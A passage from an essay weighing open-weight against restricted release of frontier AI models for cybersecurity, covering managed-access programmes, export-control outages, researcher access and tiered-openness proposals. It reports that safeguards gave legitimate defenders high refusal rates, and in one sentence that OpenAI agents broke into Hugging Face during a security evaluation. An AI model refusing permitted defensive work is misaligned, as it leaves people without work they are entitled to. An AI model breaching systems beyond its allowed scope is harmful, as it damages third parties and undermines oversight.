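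In an earlier version of this approach, Project Glasswing, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to trusted defenders. Fasano and colleagues say it led to the discovery of more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak, and in August 2026 gave vetted defenders a less restricted model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. But safeguards that block attackers had also been blocking defenders, many of whom had run into high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

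Some defenders have used open models. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hosted models can also become unavailable. In June the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and both went offline worldwide for 18 days, according to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*. Nobody can switch off a downloaded model this way. Seger and colleagues counted a developer's power to withdraw access as a safety feature, but that power is also a risk for a hospital or small company that depends on the model.

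Researchers can also test a model more freely when they can download its weights. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers. When CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3 before its weights were public, they could run only some of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. An unknown graduate student would probably get no better access than these two government institutes. But American companies let CAISI test closed models with some safeguards disabled, so negotiated access can go well beyond what customers get.

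The report's 2023 claim that interpretability methods did not yet work on the largest models is now outdated. In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* applied one such method to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then selling, and identified millions of internal features, many of which matched recognisable concepts. Templeton and colleagues, who did the work, were at Anthropic and had the weights. AISI now lists safety research that requires weights among the benefits of open models, including some by its own team. But researchers may not need public weights, since a gated download or a research API with deep access to the model might serve them just as well.

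Managed access will also achieve less if AI coding agents can reliably re-create restricted biological AI tools from limited published information, a possibility the report does not cover. In October 2026 AISI published a test of whether agents can do this.

### What does one developer's restraint achieve if others release?

The leading open model in 2023 came from Meta, an American company, but the strongest in 2026 are Chinese. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when Z.ai released it in June. Kimi K3 beat it on cyber tests in July, and GLM-5.3 led Epoch AI's cyber ranking in October. An American company that withholds its weights therefore cannot keep open models from advancing.

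The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that restriction is self-defeating because it controls a particular model while the capability spreads anyway. It points to the security firms Vidoc and Aisle, which used older open models in parallel to get results comparable to those of Mythos Preview on the same software. It also argues that developers in Jakarta or Nairobi who cannot rely on American models will choose Chinese ones. R Street prefers voluntary guidelines, investment in checking models for tampering, and a competitive American ecosystem of open models.

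The argument about users is stronger than the one about capability. R Street says GLM-5.2 performs within one percentage point of leading American models, but in CAISI's results the gap depends on the test. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on difficult science questions, against 92.9% for Mythos Preview. It scored 21.4% against 57.2% on building attacks, and 41.7% against 80.1% on rewriting programs in another language. An attacker can benefit from using a group of older models to find flaws, but turning those flaws into working attacks is harder, and the closed models were well ahead at that.

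AISI responds that such a lead gives defenders "preparation time", when they can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar models without safeguards. Software companies seem to be using this time. The head of the NCSC said in November 2026 that major providers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

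But these fixes still have to reach users, and Epoch AI's Firefox experiment shows that until they do, attackers can use a published fix as a guide. According to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), an NCSC official argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told The Next Web that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted in the same article, called this overstated because a hospital cannot change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. A few months' delay probably helps a browser maker a great deal but does little for a hospital with old computers.

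*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan and colleagues), dated July 2025 and posted to a public archive in February 2026, proposes a middle course in which a model's degree of openness depends on demonstrated safety. Government institutes would help set risk thresholds and testing methods, and most models could remain open. If a model crossed a threshold but had clear scientific value, only verified researchers could download it, much as the UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical data. Others might experiment with the model in a "sandbox", without access to its weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

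This is close to what Seger and colleagues proposed, with more detail about who would set the standards. It has the same difficulty with competitors, because, as Özcan and colleagues acknowledge, one company can withhold a model as dangerous while another freely publishes something similar. Their scheme would need Chinese developers to take part, and they found no international agreement on open weights that it could build on.

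One hopeful sign is that Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights and gave safety as a reason. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, said that, to their knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly done this before. But the delay was short. Z.ai had announced the model by mid-August, and Lee and Barry were ranking it as an open-weight model by mid-October.

The best test of whether such delays help would be to track the flaws that defenders found while a closed model was ahead, and count how many organisations had fixed them before a comparable open model came out. The NCSC reported a rise in attacks that began in September, around the time GLM-5.3 was spreading. But the agency also blamed resold access to other models, so the timing alone cannot show how much the open weights contributed.
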